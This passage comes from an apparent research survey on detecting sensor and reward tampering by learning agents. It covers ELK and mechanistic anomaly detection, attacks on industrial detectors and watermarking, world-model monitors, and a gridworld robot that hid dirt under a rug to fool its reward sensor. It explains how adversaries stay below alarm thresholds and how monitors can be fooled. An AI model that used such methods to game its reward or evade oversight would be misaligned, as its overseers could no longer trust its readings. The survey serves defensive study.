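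The likeness is limited, however. The sensor theorems can combine different kinds of instrument through the plant's equations. The reward theorem uses no such relations and requires repeated reports of the same quantity, so it is closer to hardware redundancy than to analytical redundancy. It also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, which a detector has to work out from readings. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if that information is hidden or corrupt, or if the agent's actions change the corruption function, as building a delusion box around itself would.

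The two results also protect different parties. The reward theorem helps an agent that tries to maximise true reward and needs to know what it is. An agent that maximises observed reward could use the same reports to learn exactly which states are corrupt and seek them out. An overseer could take the same vote, but only over reports that the agent had not altered before they reached the overseer.

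### Objectives that remove the incentive

Detection would matter less if the agent gained nothing by tampering. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues look for objectives that remove the incentive. They draw the agent's situation as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Tampering with a sensor can help the agent only if a path runs from an action, through the sensor's state, to the agent's reward. If the design removes every such path, the agent has no incentive to tamper, however capable it becomes. They do not expect physical isolation or encryption of the reward system to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

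One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations instead of the latest reading. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a function that rewards only that behaviour will not reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues concede that this has little practical use, because a designer who knew the right behaviour could simply program it.

The more promising remedy, which comes from Hibbard, is to reward the agent according to what it believes about the world. A planning agent often has a predictive model that summarises past actions and observations in a belief state. In the tank, suppose the agent jams the float at 1.5 m while the flow meters show that the water is at 1.0 m. The agent would gain from this if its reward were based on the gauge, but not if it were based on the belief state, provided that the agent's model accounts for the jamming. The belief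 state plays much the same role as an observer's estimate, so this remedy uses analytical redundancy to set the reward instead of to sound an alarm.

It moves the problem from the sensor to the model, since an agent might now gain by corrupting its own beliefs. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by having the agent judge every plan by its current model, as though that model would go on choosing its actions. It then has no incentive to change the model. The result requires a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. (A similar device protects the reward function itself: an agent that judges future outcomes by its present reward function gains nothing by installing a more generous one.)

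Even then, the agent will do the intended task only if two conditions hold. The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent can gain reward from beliefs that the function misinterprets. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, because otherwise the belief state need not represent it. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it after tampering, so tracking the real diamonds helps its model predict later observations.

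The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note in defence of Hibbard's idea, agrees but argues that an agent with a bad model will suffer simpler disasters first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is only partly convincing, because an agent's model may be good enough for daily work and still be wrong about one sensor. Even the observer in the balanced tank, which had an exact model of the water, produced an estimate that came to agree with a gauge reading 20 cm too high.

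The argument also concerns the objective that designers give an agent. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces an agent with a different objective. They call for tests of whether practical versions behave as the theory predicts. Until such tests succeed, a designer who uses a belief-based reward still has reason to check the sensors. The reward also works only if the sensors are informative.

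### Plans that only look good

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner searches for actions whose predicted readings look good to people. In the main example, the system guards a diamond in a vault, and a plan may keep the diamond safe or merely put a convincing picture in front of the camera. The model may contain the information that the picture is fake, although the predicted image doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the model to report that information.

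A planner can corrupt its sensors' measurements without aiming to deceive anyone. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* argues that if corrupting the measurements is easier than achieving the goal, a search for results that look good will tend to find the corruption. Better sensors delay this, but may also produce a system that works well for a long time and then fails suddenly once it is capable enough to defeat them.

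The model normally predicts readings that agree because it expects the sensors to reflect one real world, but after skilful tampering it does so because someone designed the readings to agree. A residual test checks only whether the readings agree, so it would pass both cases. ARC hopes to tell them apart by examining the model's internal calculations and raising an alarm when a good-looking prediction arises through an unusual mechanism.

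No one knows whether an efficient procedure can always tell two mechanisms apart. ARC's hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by picking a random smaller number $a$ and testing whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Nearly all composite numbers fail for some choice of $a$, but the rare Carmichael numbers pass for every choice. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

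Suppose someone uses the Fermat test to search for a prime with a second property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions predicted to produce images of a safe diamond may return a plan to tamper with the camera. If the predictor works like the Fermat test, nothing in its calculations distinguishes a safe diamond from a tampered camera, so it could not report the tampering even if its training rewarded honest answers.

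Better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, and ARC knows of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that lacks an efficient test. It gives the lack of a counterexample limited weight, partly because nobody has yet defined "different mechanisms" precisely. Mathematicians also had the Fermat test long before they found the better ones, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive the better tests from it automatically. In the post, ARC put the chance at about 20 percent that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, ARC argues, interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, cannot solve the problem alone either.

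### More sensors, and sensors held in reserve

An engineer would naturally respond by making tampering harder than the task, using many different sensors and teams that try to defeat them. ARC takes this approach seriously. Other AI systems could help design the sensors and find their weaknesses. Reviewers could reject a plan without proof of tampering if its record contained something suspicious that the system could have avoided.

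A forum post, *some hacky elk ideas*, makes a proposal closer to analytical redundancy. The engineers keep some sensors out of the planner's objective and compare the predicted readings of those sensors with the predicted readings of the others. The planner chooses its actions $A$ to maximise

$$\mathbb E\bigl[u(\mathrm{Obs}_{>n}) \mid do(A),\ \mathrm{Obs}_{\le n}\bigr]$$

where $u$ scores how good the readings look, $\mathrm{Obs}_{\le n}$ are the scored sensors' readings before the plan begins, and $\mathrm{Obs}_{>n}$ are their readings afterwards. The reserved sensors do not appear in the formula, so the planner gains nothing by fooling them. If fooling them costs anything at all, it will not do so on purpose. In the tank, this would mean rewarding the agent on the gauge and never letting the flow meters affect its reward.

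The planner could still fool the reserved sensors by accident. Comments on the post point out that a screen placed far from two neighbouring cameras fools both, even if only one of them is scored. Adding more scored cameras can make this worse, because the easiest way to fool many of them may be a counterfeit diamond, which fools every camera in the room. A reserved sensor is most useful when it measures something quite different, such as weight.

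The comparison also becomes weaker evidence with repeated use. If engineers redesign the system each time the reserved sensors reveal tampering, and stop when the two sets of sensors agree, they may have selected a design that fools both. One commenter treats the check as nearly single-use, while another expects it to remain useful for several rounds if the reserved sensors are hard to fool and little information about them leaks into the design.

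ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how additional checks could fail against a very capable system. An AI might find the extra sensors and tamper with them too. An experiment to check the vault afterwards would rely on instruments that the AI might already have altered. If the AI proposed the experiment, the experiment itself could do the tampering. ARC claims that these failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are.

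ARC has two broader reasons for not relying on stronger sensors. First, if a reading is whatever number ends up in a dataset, then changing the dataset falsifies every sensor's reading at once. Second, ARC considers it dangerous to depend on AI systems that only strong physical defences keep from tampering. The first reason matters little if the agent cannot reach the place where all the readings are collected.

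## Tests of detectors on industrial plants and simulators

Engineers test detectors by feeding them false readings, on scaled-down plants or in simulation, and recording whether an alarm sounds and what happens to the plant before it does. The adversary in these tests represents an intruder or a disgruntled employee. Detectors usually catch false readings that follow a fixed script but do much worse against an adversary that adjusts its readings to the detector. Several tests measured how much harm such an adversary can do without setting off an alarm.

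### Harm as the measure of a detector

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues first tested detectors on a room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages. In one stage, a pump adds acid to hold the water's pH near 7. They falsified the pH sensor's readings so that the pump kept running, and in another trial made the pump ignore commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped. With the chance of a false alarm set at 1 percent, a plain threshold on the residual detected the sensor attack but missed the pump attack. A cumulative-sum test detected both, as well as a series of random falsifications.

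Urbina and colleagues were not satisfied with this perfect score, because none of the falsifications took account of the detector. They next assumed an adversary that knows the model, the test and the alarm threshold, and always stays just below that threshold. The detection rate against such an adversary is zero by definition, so they measured how far it can push a chosen quantity off course per unit of time, and weighed that harm against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors give false alarms equally often, the better one allows less harm.

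Linear models of the acid dosing did badly by this measure. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes. The adversary could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes against a linear model and in just over five against the better of two nonlinear ones, and could eventually do so against every model.

The results were better for a water tank, where the model is inflow minus outflow. The controller closes the inlet when the gauge reads 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so to cause a spill the adversary has to build up an error of 0.3 m before the false reading reaches 0.8 m. In 20 undetected falsifications, which lasted 40 minutes on average, a plain threshold allowed a large spill unless it was set so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative-sum test prevented a spill at a setting that gave 170 minutes between false alarms, a figure based on only about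 three false alarms in eight hours of normal running.

This test does not contradict Sui and colleagues' proof that the error in such a tank can grow without limit. The falsification ended when the gauge reached 0.8 m, so the error had little time to grow. An agent rewarded for every minute that a gauge shows the right level would have no such stopping point.

Urbina and colleagues also used data from a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers. A model that combined two closely related signals restricted the adversary more than a model of one signal, provided the adversary could falsify only one of them. In a simulated power grid, the adversary could do roughly a tenth as much harm when the detector's model included the controller's commands as when it used past readings alone. A controller that responds to accumulated error brought the grid's frequency back to normal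 when the adversary corrupted the actuators, but it gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings because it calculates the error from those readings.

### A simulated chemical plant

Two later tests used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant built around a reactor. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained detectors to predict each of five safety-critical readings from 36 other sensors and nine control signals. Their attacker knows the plant and the detectors completely but can falsify readings from only a limited number of sensors. In one run, two hours of false readings drove the reactor's pressure above 3,000 kPa, at which the reactor could explode.

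The neural networks predicted untampered readings more accurately than linear regression did, but they often let the adversary shift a critical reading much further without triggering an alarm. Averaging the two kinds of prediction did not solve this problem. A detector's accuracy on untampered data is therefore a poor guide to how far an adversary can shift readings undetected.

Ghafouri and colleagues then adjusted the thresholds of the linear detectors, starting from a target of one false alarm an hour. They lowered the threshold for the liquid level in a purifying column, which the adversary could shift most, and raised it for the reactor's temperature, which the adversary could shift least. Repeating this step substantially reduced the largest shift the adversary could cause, without increasing the total number of false alarms. The method needs no extra hardware, but it depends on a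 correct estimate of which sensors the adversary can reach.

In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulated the same plant with a chi-squared detector set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Their adversary knew how the plant and the detector behaved, and slowly shifted the reactor's liquid-level reading. The reactor overflowed 34 to 37 hours later without an alarm. The lack of alarms is odd, because at one sample every 1.8 seconds, a 5 percent rate should produce about 100 false alarms an hour. Either the threshold was looser in practice than its nominal rate implies, or an operator could have noticed that the usual false alarms had stopped.

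Azzam and colleagues also tested an early warning that calculates whether, and how soon, a hidden adversary could drive the plant from its current estimated state to a dangerous one. It does not look for falsification. Its high-level warning came about 19 hours before the overflow and, in a second run, 13 hours before excess pressure caused damage. A low-level warning was already on most of the time before the first attack began, so operators can learn little from that level.

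### Learned detectors on water testbeds

*Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) reports that in an earlier contest between seven detection algorithms on a water distribution network, the only entry based on a physical model did best. Many later detectors instead use neural networks that learn normal behaviour from recordings. These recordings usually come from SWaT, a six-stage treatment plant in Singapore, and WADI, a testbed for water distribution. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) still treats both as established benchmarks.

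Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a neural network that predicts the next readings, combined with a cumulative-sum test. Their adversary is an insider who knows the network completely and can alter the data on its way to the controllers. The insider tries both to hide attacks and to cause false alarms. These are the results for the largest alterations they tried:

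| Testbed and data altered | Attacked moments flagged | Alarms that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, nothing | 86% | 96% | 89.40% |
| SWaT, sensors only | 58% | 65% | 48.78% |
| SWaT, sensors and actuators | 84% | 12% | 28.84% |
| WADI, nothing | 70% | 62% | 71.36% |
| WADI, sensors only | 67% | 42% | 49.88% |
| WADI, sensors and actuators | 95% | 33% | 32.23% |

The lowest accuracies reflect false alarms more than missed attacks. When both sensors and actuators were altered, the SWaT detector flagged 84 percent of attacked moments, but only 12 percent of its alarms were correct. The fall from 86 to 58 percent when only the sensors were altered is more relevant to an agent that hides its false readings. Jia and colleagues relabelled the altered data before scoring, so the rows are not strictly comparable. They also used recorded attacks to set the detector's alarm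 limits, which inflates its original score.

SWaT's controllers also contain simple rules about how sensors and actuators must agree, such as one that requires a valve to be open 12 seconds after the water drops below a certain level. These rules caught 88.12 percent of the falsifications designed to fool only the neural network. When the adversary could also find out whether its data passed the rules, it produced data that passed them and still cut the network's accuracy to 39.56 percent. Classifiers trained to recognise altered SWaT data were at least 99 percent accurate on alterations like those in their training, but several did no better than chance on other kinds.

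Newer tests report faster detection. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares a model-based detector with two learned ones on a recorded SWaT attack that manipulated water levels for more than eight minutes. The model-based detector raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, and the learned ones after 88.0 and 112.5 seconds. The comparison covers only one attack, and the recording is old, so the attackers could not have adapted to any of the three detectors.

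*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulated an adversary that moves the plant away from its set point and corrects the readings to hide the change. Each detector's threshold was just above its highest score in attack-free runs, so there were no false alarms in those runs. PASAD, a detector that learns a signal's normal pattern from past data, gave a clear alarm soon after the attack began. A cumulative-sum test crossed its threshold much later and only by a small margin. The simulation's noise and model error probably helped the detectors, since the proofs about learning adversaries show that an error in the adversary's model leaves a trace.

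### A secret signal in the commands

All these detectors are passive, meaning they only compare the readings and commands they receive. An active check, called physical watermarking, also adds a small, secret random signal to the commands. Readings that have not been tampered with must then show the plant's response to that signal.

*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) describes the simplest version. The controller chooses a command $u(k)$, the actuator adds a random number $e(k)$, and the plant responds according to

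$$y(k+1) = a\,y(k) + b\,[u(k) + e(k)] + w(k)$$

where $w(k)$ is ordinary noise. The detector knows $e(k)$ and includes its effect in the prediction, so with honest readings the residual is just $w(k)$. Suppose an adversary plays back an old recording instead. The recording contains the plant's response to an old signal $e'(k)$, and if the controller's own commands are about the same as before, the residual becomes

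$$r(k+1) = w'(k) + b\,[e'(k) - e(k)]$$

where $w'(k)$ is the noise in the recording. Its variance rises from $\sigma_w^2$ to $\sigma_w^2 + 2b^2\sigma_e^2$.

In the balanced tank, suppose the noise and the secret signal each move the level by about 2 cm per step. A replay then triples the variance of the residual. A chi-squared test set for 1 percent false alarms would flag about 14 percent of the replayed readings, so an alarm would come after about seven readings, or 70 seconds. Without the signal, a replay recorded under the same conditions would look normal. The signal would also easily expose a jammed float, even while the inflow and outflow balance, because the float's reading would not respond to it.

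### DynaMark and the cost of a stronger signal

A stronger signal exposes a replay sooner but disturbs the plant more. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the signal's strength on machine tools. The detector combines successive chi-squared results into a running probability that a replay is under way. The learning program earns reward for keeping the signal weak, keeping the machine on course and moving that probability towards 0 or 1.

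In a test on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, the adversary could read and alter every sensor reading and command. It recorded normal operation, then played the recording back to the controller and detector while reversing the commands sent to the machine. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent per reading, the first alarm came about one step after the replay began. The estimated probability of an attack reached 95 percent within 15 steps.

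Aftabi and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward missing, which shows how much the detection worsens control. The last column gives the machine's average deviation, before any attack, from the course it would have followed without the signal. This deviation is a percentage of the commanded position, calculated from their figures.

| What the program earns reward for | Steps to first alarm | Replayed readings that set off an alarm | Deviation in normal running |
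|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal, staying on course and confident detection | 1.0 | 69% | 4% |
| Weak signal and staying on course | 9.3 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Weak signal only | 34 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Confident detection only | 0 | 99.8% | 390% |

The full version's 4 percent deviation is large for precision machining. Limiting the signal to a quarter of its maximum strength cut the deviation to about 1.5 percent, but the first alarm then took 16.5 steps on average, and this delay varied widely between trained versions.

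The researchers repeated the test on a simulated mass-spring-damper system with nonlinear forces and heavy-tailed noise, and then on a real stepper motor. They trained the program on an emulator of the motor before connecting it to the hardware. The estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples of the start of the replay. They also used the emulator to compare DynaMark with signals designed from a single linear model of the motor. Those signals were either more costly or too weak to detect the replay reliably, because the motor behaves differently at different speeds.

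*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the method to a controller that relies on a depth camera. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays when it used a secret signal, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and none without the signal. This test is closer to the case of an agent that deceives a camera, although the false images were still recordings.

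### Who must not know the signal

The method assumes that the adversary cannot produce readings that match the current secret signal. DynaMark's adversary could intercept the commands that carry the signal, but it only replayed old readings and did not use the commands. Khojasteh and colleagues' adversary defeats secret signals by using the commands it sees.

The assumption that the signal is secret may fail if the agent issues or sees the commands, because it may then generate the signal or receive it along with the command. A designer could instead add the signal at the actuator, after the agent has chosen its command. This works only if the agent can't access the actuator's record of the signal or work out the signal from the plant's response in time to use it. No test input, even a secret one, would expose a constant offset in a linear plant.

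Some sensors also measure things that nobody can control. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) rules out secret signals for pedestrian counters because an operator has no command that moves the crowd.

Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, object to adding secret signals to commands because the signals disturb critical processes. They instead identify each sensor by its noise, which differs slightly even between sensors of the same model because of small manufacturing differences. On SWaT and WADI, this method identified sensors with 90 to 97 percent accuracy. Because it judges each sensor separately, it doesn't fail when many sensors give false readings, as checks based on a plant model can. But it needs a batch of readings before it can decide, and it tests only which sensor produced the data, not whether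 that sensor was measuring what it should. If an agent holds an object under an ultrasonic level gauge, the readings still come from the genuine gauge and may carry its usual noise.

### Scripted attacks, small plants and known times

Urbina and colleagues explain that no single setting can measure both false alarms and harm well. Data from a working plant gives the best estimate of false alarms, but researchers can't freely attack a plant that supplies a town. A simulation allows any attack, but its false alarms are less realistic because its noise and disturbances are invented. A testbed gives more realistic false alarms than a simulation and allows more attacks than a working plant, but some attacks could damage its equipment. Urbina and colleagues moved their tests of corrupted actuators into simulation because rapidly switching the real pumps on and off would have damaged them.

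The testbeds are small. SWaT produces about five gallons of treated water a minute, and Jia and colleagues warn that neither of their plants is on an industrial scale. They also did not establish whether the falsifications that misled their detector could have broken the plant. A large plant has more sensors to compare, but also more changes in operating conditions that a detector could mistake for tampering.

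The attacks in the recordings follow a script. According to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), the SWaT recording covers eleven days of continuous operation, with 36 staged attacks in the last four. These attacks do not change in response to the detector being tested, so a high score is weak evidence that the detector would catch an adversary that can try again after each alarm, as an agent in training does.

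Researchers also know exactly when each staged attack starts and stops, and some scoring methods use those times to give detectors extra credit. *SRLR* (2025) gives results for detectors on simulated grid control under two methods. The first scores each moment separately. The second, called point adjustment, counts a whole attack as caught if the detector flags any moment of it. The same alarms from a detector called NSIBF scored 0.75 out of 1 under the first method and 0.99 under the second.

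Attacks are also far more common in the recordings than in a working plant. About 12 percent of the moments in SWaT's test data are under attack. If a detector flags 86 percent of those moments and 1 percent of the rest, about 92 percent of its alarms are correct. In a plant where one moment in 10,000 is under attack, fewer than 1 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

None of these tests used a learned agent that controlled the plant and was rewarded according to the sensor readings. The detectors also had attack-free data to start from, such as SWaT's seven days of normal operation before the first attack. If an agent began to tamper while it was learning the task, engineers might have no clean recording of its behaviour to build a detector from.

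## Experiments that check a learned agent's observations against a predictive model

Engineers rarely have equations like the tank's for a robot that learns from camera images, so they can't easily build an observer for it by hand. A learned world model can replace the observer, and its prediction error serves as the residual. Researchers have used such residuals to detect damaged robots, unexpected forces and noisy sensors, but apparently no one has used them to detect an agent that falsifies its own readings.

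### A world model as an observer

Many of these experiments use DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a world model together with a policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions. At each step the world model computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, z_{t-1},\, a_{t-1})$$

$$\hat z_t \sim p(z \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z \mid h_t,\, x_t)$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the last action, $x_t$ the current observation, $h_t$ a memory of the past and $z_t$ a compact description of the present. The model produces $\hat z_t$ before it uses the current observation and $z_t$ afterwards, much as an observer makes a prediction and then corrects it with a reading. Another part of the network turns these descriptions into predicted observations, which a monitor can compare with the real ones.

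To build a classical observer for a linear plant, an engineer writes down the plant's equations, chooses a gain that provably makes estimation errors shrink, and calculates the alarm threshold from the noise. In a world model, both the equations and the correction step are network weights fitted to recorded experience. A world model can therefore handle images and complicated machines, but its accuracy is not guaranteed, especially in situations missing from its training data. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) derives the alarm threshold from the model's own predictions, so nobody has to set it by hand, but inaccurate predictions make the threshold less reliable.

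A small prediction error also does not guarantee good decisions. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error can reverse a model's ranking of two actions. If two actions succeed 50 and 49 percent of the time, a model that predicts 51 percent for the second is nearly right but wrongly ranks it first.

### Changes to gravity, a joint and a drone's flight

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, trained DreamerV3 agents on several tasks and then changed something while the agents worked. At each step, the world model predicted the next 16 observations. The residual was the average size of the error over those predictions:

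$$e_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\bigr|, \qquad n = 16$$

They calculated a second residual in the same way from predicted and actual rewards.

In one simulation, Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50 percent while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure fell repeatedly, and the residual rose with each fall. In another, they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm held a ball in place, and the smoothed residual rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But it had already reached about 1.5 earlier in the run, when the arm was picking up the ball normally, so a fixed threshold low enough to catch the faulty elbow would also have caused a false alarm. The elbow's speed showed the fault much more clearly than the average did. Some other changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average, so Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual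 quantities.

They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew around a square. The residual peaked clearly at the blow, although it fluctuated more in normal flight than it had in simulation. These are example runs, with no detection or false-alarm rates reported.

The researchers caused all of these disturbances, which affected the machine or the forces on it but not its sensors. The agents gained nothing from them, and some agents could no longer do their tasks. The residuals did expose some real measurement problems, such as flipped coordinate axes and delayed sensor readings, when the team moved the agent from simulation to the drone.

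### Rejecting the sensors that surprise the model

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, corrupted the observations themselves. Their residual is the world model's surprise, which measures how far an observation shifts the model's description of the present from what it had predicted:

$$S_t = \mathrm{KL}\bigl[\,q(z \mid h_t, x_t)\;\|\;p(z \mid h_t)\,\bigr]$$

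KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If an agent has several sensors, the method first calculates the surprise from each one alone. It then removes sensors one by one, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. For seven sensors this takes at most 14 calculations, whereas trying every combination would take 128. The researchers hid random sensors during training so that the model could work without them.

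They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks with three camera views. In CARLA they corrupted up to five sensors with random noise, glare, jumps in brightness or delays, and gave the agent no indication that they had done so. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's driving score often fell to zero or below, while the score of the agent that rejected sensors with surprising readings fell much less. The researchers measured success mainly by these scores, not by how often the method correctly identified the corrupted sensors.

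An agent with a single camera can reject a bad image and rely on its predictions until a better one arrives. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which images to reject. One used surprise, and the other used a classifier trained on images with and without random noise. These are the average driving scores when they corrupted three-quarters of the images:

| Corruption | Classifier trained on random noise | Surprise |
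|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked areas | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Brightness jumps | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The scores varied widely, but the classifier clearly failed on some kinds of corruption that were not in its training data. Surprise did worse on random noise but kept the average score above zero for every kind of corruption.

This is the closest of these studies to sensor tampering, because the observations were false. However, the researchers injected the corruption, the agent did not benefit from it, and every test with several sensors left at least one uncorrupted. Several of the CARLA "sensors" are different drawings of the same overhead map, so an agent that falsified the map's source could corrupt them all at once.

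Rejecting the sensors that differ most from a model's predictions could even help a tampering agent. Suppose a tank's gauge has jammed at its usual 1.5 m while the flow meters correctly show an unusual outflow. If the model predicts the usual level, the flow meters may differ more from its predictions than the jammed gauge does, and be rejected.

### A monitor outside the machine

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, monitored a robotic crane that five people took turns operating. AWARE combines a world model's prediction error with a running estimate of the crane's dynamics, such as the strength of its motors. The world model and the estimator both learned from a simulation in which motor strength varied between 50 and 150 percent of normal.

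The researchers recorded 240 runs on the real crane, of which 80 were normal. In 40 others, the load or its cable was hit. In the remaining 120, they cut one motor's speed to 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of what the operator had commanded. They scored the detector by average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the detector becomes more sensitive. A perfect detector scores 1, and random alarms would score 0.17.

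| Signal | Motion capture and the crane's own sensors | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Estimated dynamics | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Both (AWARE) | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Best competing method | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Prediction error detected blows better than the estimated dynamics did, but the estimated dynamics were better at detecting mild motor problems and much less sensitive to camera noise. Using only cameras, AWARE also identified the weakened motor 88 percent of the time.

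AWARE is the only one of the three systems whose monitor is separate from the controller. When it uses only cameras, it takes no data from the crane's sensors, so software controlling the crane could not falsify the monitor's data directly. The software could still block a camera or move the load out of view, but Beddow and colleagues excluded runs with such failures because they wanted to test for faults in the crane. No learned agent controlled the crane, and nobody earned a reward for causing a fault.

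### When the model learns the false readings

Domberg and Schildbach assume that when the world model predicts badly, the policy is also in an unfamiliar situation, because both learned from the same data. This is reasonable for a disturbance such as a blow from a broomstick. But if an agent tampered with its sensors during training, the false readings would be part of that data, and the world model could learn to predict them, which would keep the residual small. None of the three studies tested this case.

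The nearest evidence comes from systems designed to learn from a change. In Domberg and Schildbach's follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), the system began retraining both the world model and the policy when either residual moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average. It used only data from after the change.

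After the gear ratio of a random joint in a simulated walking figure was halved, most of the tracked measures were heading back to their earlier values within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, even though the joint was still damaged. In a simulated four-legged robot with a weakened hind leg, the error in the model's predictions of its own internal state fell below its pre-damage level.

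The method is meant to do this, because a robot with a permanent fault needs an accurate model of its new condition. But if the change were a false reading, the same process could train the model to treat that reading as normal. Discarding the older data would make this worse by removing the record of how the sensor used to behave.

The average residual can also hide a change. When the researchers put socks on a model car's rear wheels to reduce their grip, the reward fell by about 20 percent and the error in the predicted turning speed peaked clearly, but the average error in the predicted observations barely changed. The system was still retrained a second time, and the policy learned to drive slightly slower.

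Beddow and colleagues measured a similar effect directly. AWARE usually predicts what the crane would do if its dynamics were still normal. In one version, they based the predictions on the latest estimate of the dynamics instead, and the average precision of the prediction error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with motion capture and from 0.59 to 0.50 with cameras. A model that adapts to a fault predicts the faulty machine better, so the fault leaves a smaller residual. This matters for newer designs such as *ε-WM* (2026), a world model for robots that starts adapting as soon as a prediction fails.

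These experiments involved changed machines rather than false sensors, so they support the concern only by analogy. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* addresses tampering directly, using the example of the diamond in the vault. An excellent predictor of camera images can be accurate whether the diamond is safe or someone has tampered with the cameras, so prediction error cannot distinguish the two cases.

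Adding sensors that the model was never asked to predict may not solve this. ARC worries that a model could learn to predict those readings too, and then answer questions the way a person who had seen every sensor's readings would. It would then report no tampering whenever all the readings looked normal to people.

### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to use an observer or a world model to check the readings of an agent that has learned to corrupt its own sensors. Some studies have tested detectors against outside attackers. Other studies have trained agents that tamper, but these studies provide no residual to check.

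Koley, Adhikary and Dey (2021) report the closest test of a detector in *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a Kalman filter with a chi-squared test, in a simulation of a vehicle following a path. The attacker could falsify readings and commands, and could see the detector's current threshold. It was rewarded for pushing the vehicle towards danger undetected. A second learning program adjusted the threshold and the number of readings the test combined.

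Koley and colleagues report a detection rate of 91 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, but the two figures come from different conditions. The detection rate applies when the attack leaves its largest trace. In the attack they show, the program started with a threshold of 1 over four readings, which ordinary noise would exceed about 91 percent of the time even without an attack. When there was no attack, the program used a threshold of 12. The result therefore depends on the program lowering the threshold only during attacks. The attacker was also an outsider, and a separate controller that took no part in the attack drove the vehicle.

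*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) also protects an honest agent. Its detector correctly classified at least 95 percent of untampered observations and, with some exceptions, missed fewer than 4 percent of attacked ones.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent that profited from false readings. A simulated cleaning robot earned reward based on how many squares its sensor showed as clean. It could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the sensor gave the same reading in both cases. After 500 rounds of training, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor but delivered no dirt to the bin.

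Osei proves that the drop in visible dirt equals the number of deliveries, plus the number of times the robot covered dirt, plus any dirt it still carried at the end. This is effectively a redundancy relation. A bin counter that the robot could not alter would have exposed the tampering, because visible dirt disappeared while the count would have stayed at zero. Osei used the relation to design a penalty instead of an alarm. A robot retrained with the penalty and some demonstrations of honest cleaning stopped hiding dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. Both robots were trained and tested on a single layout.

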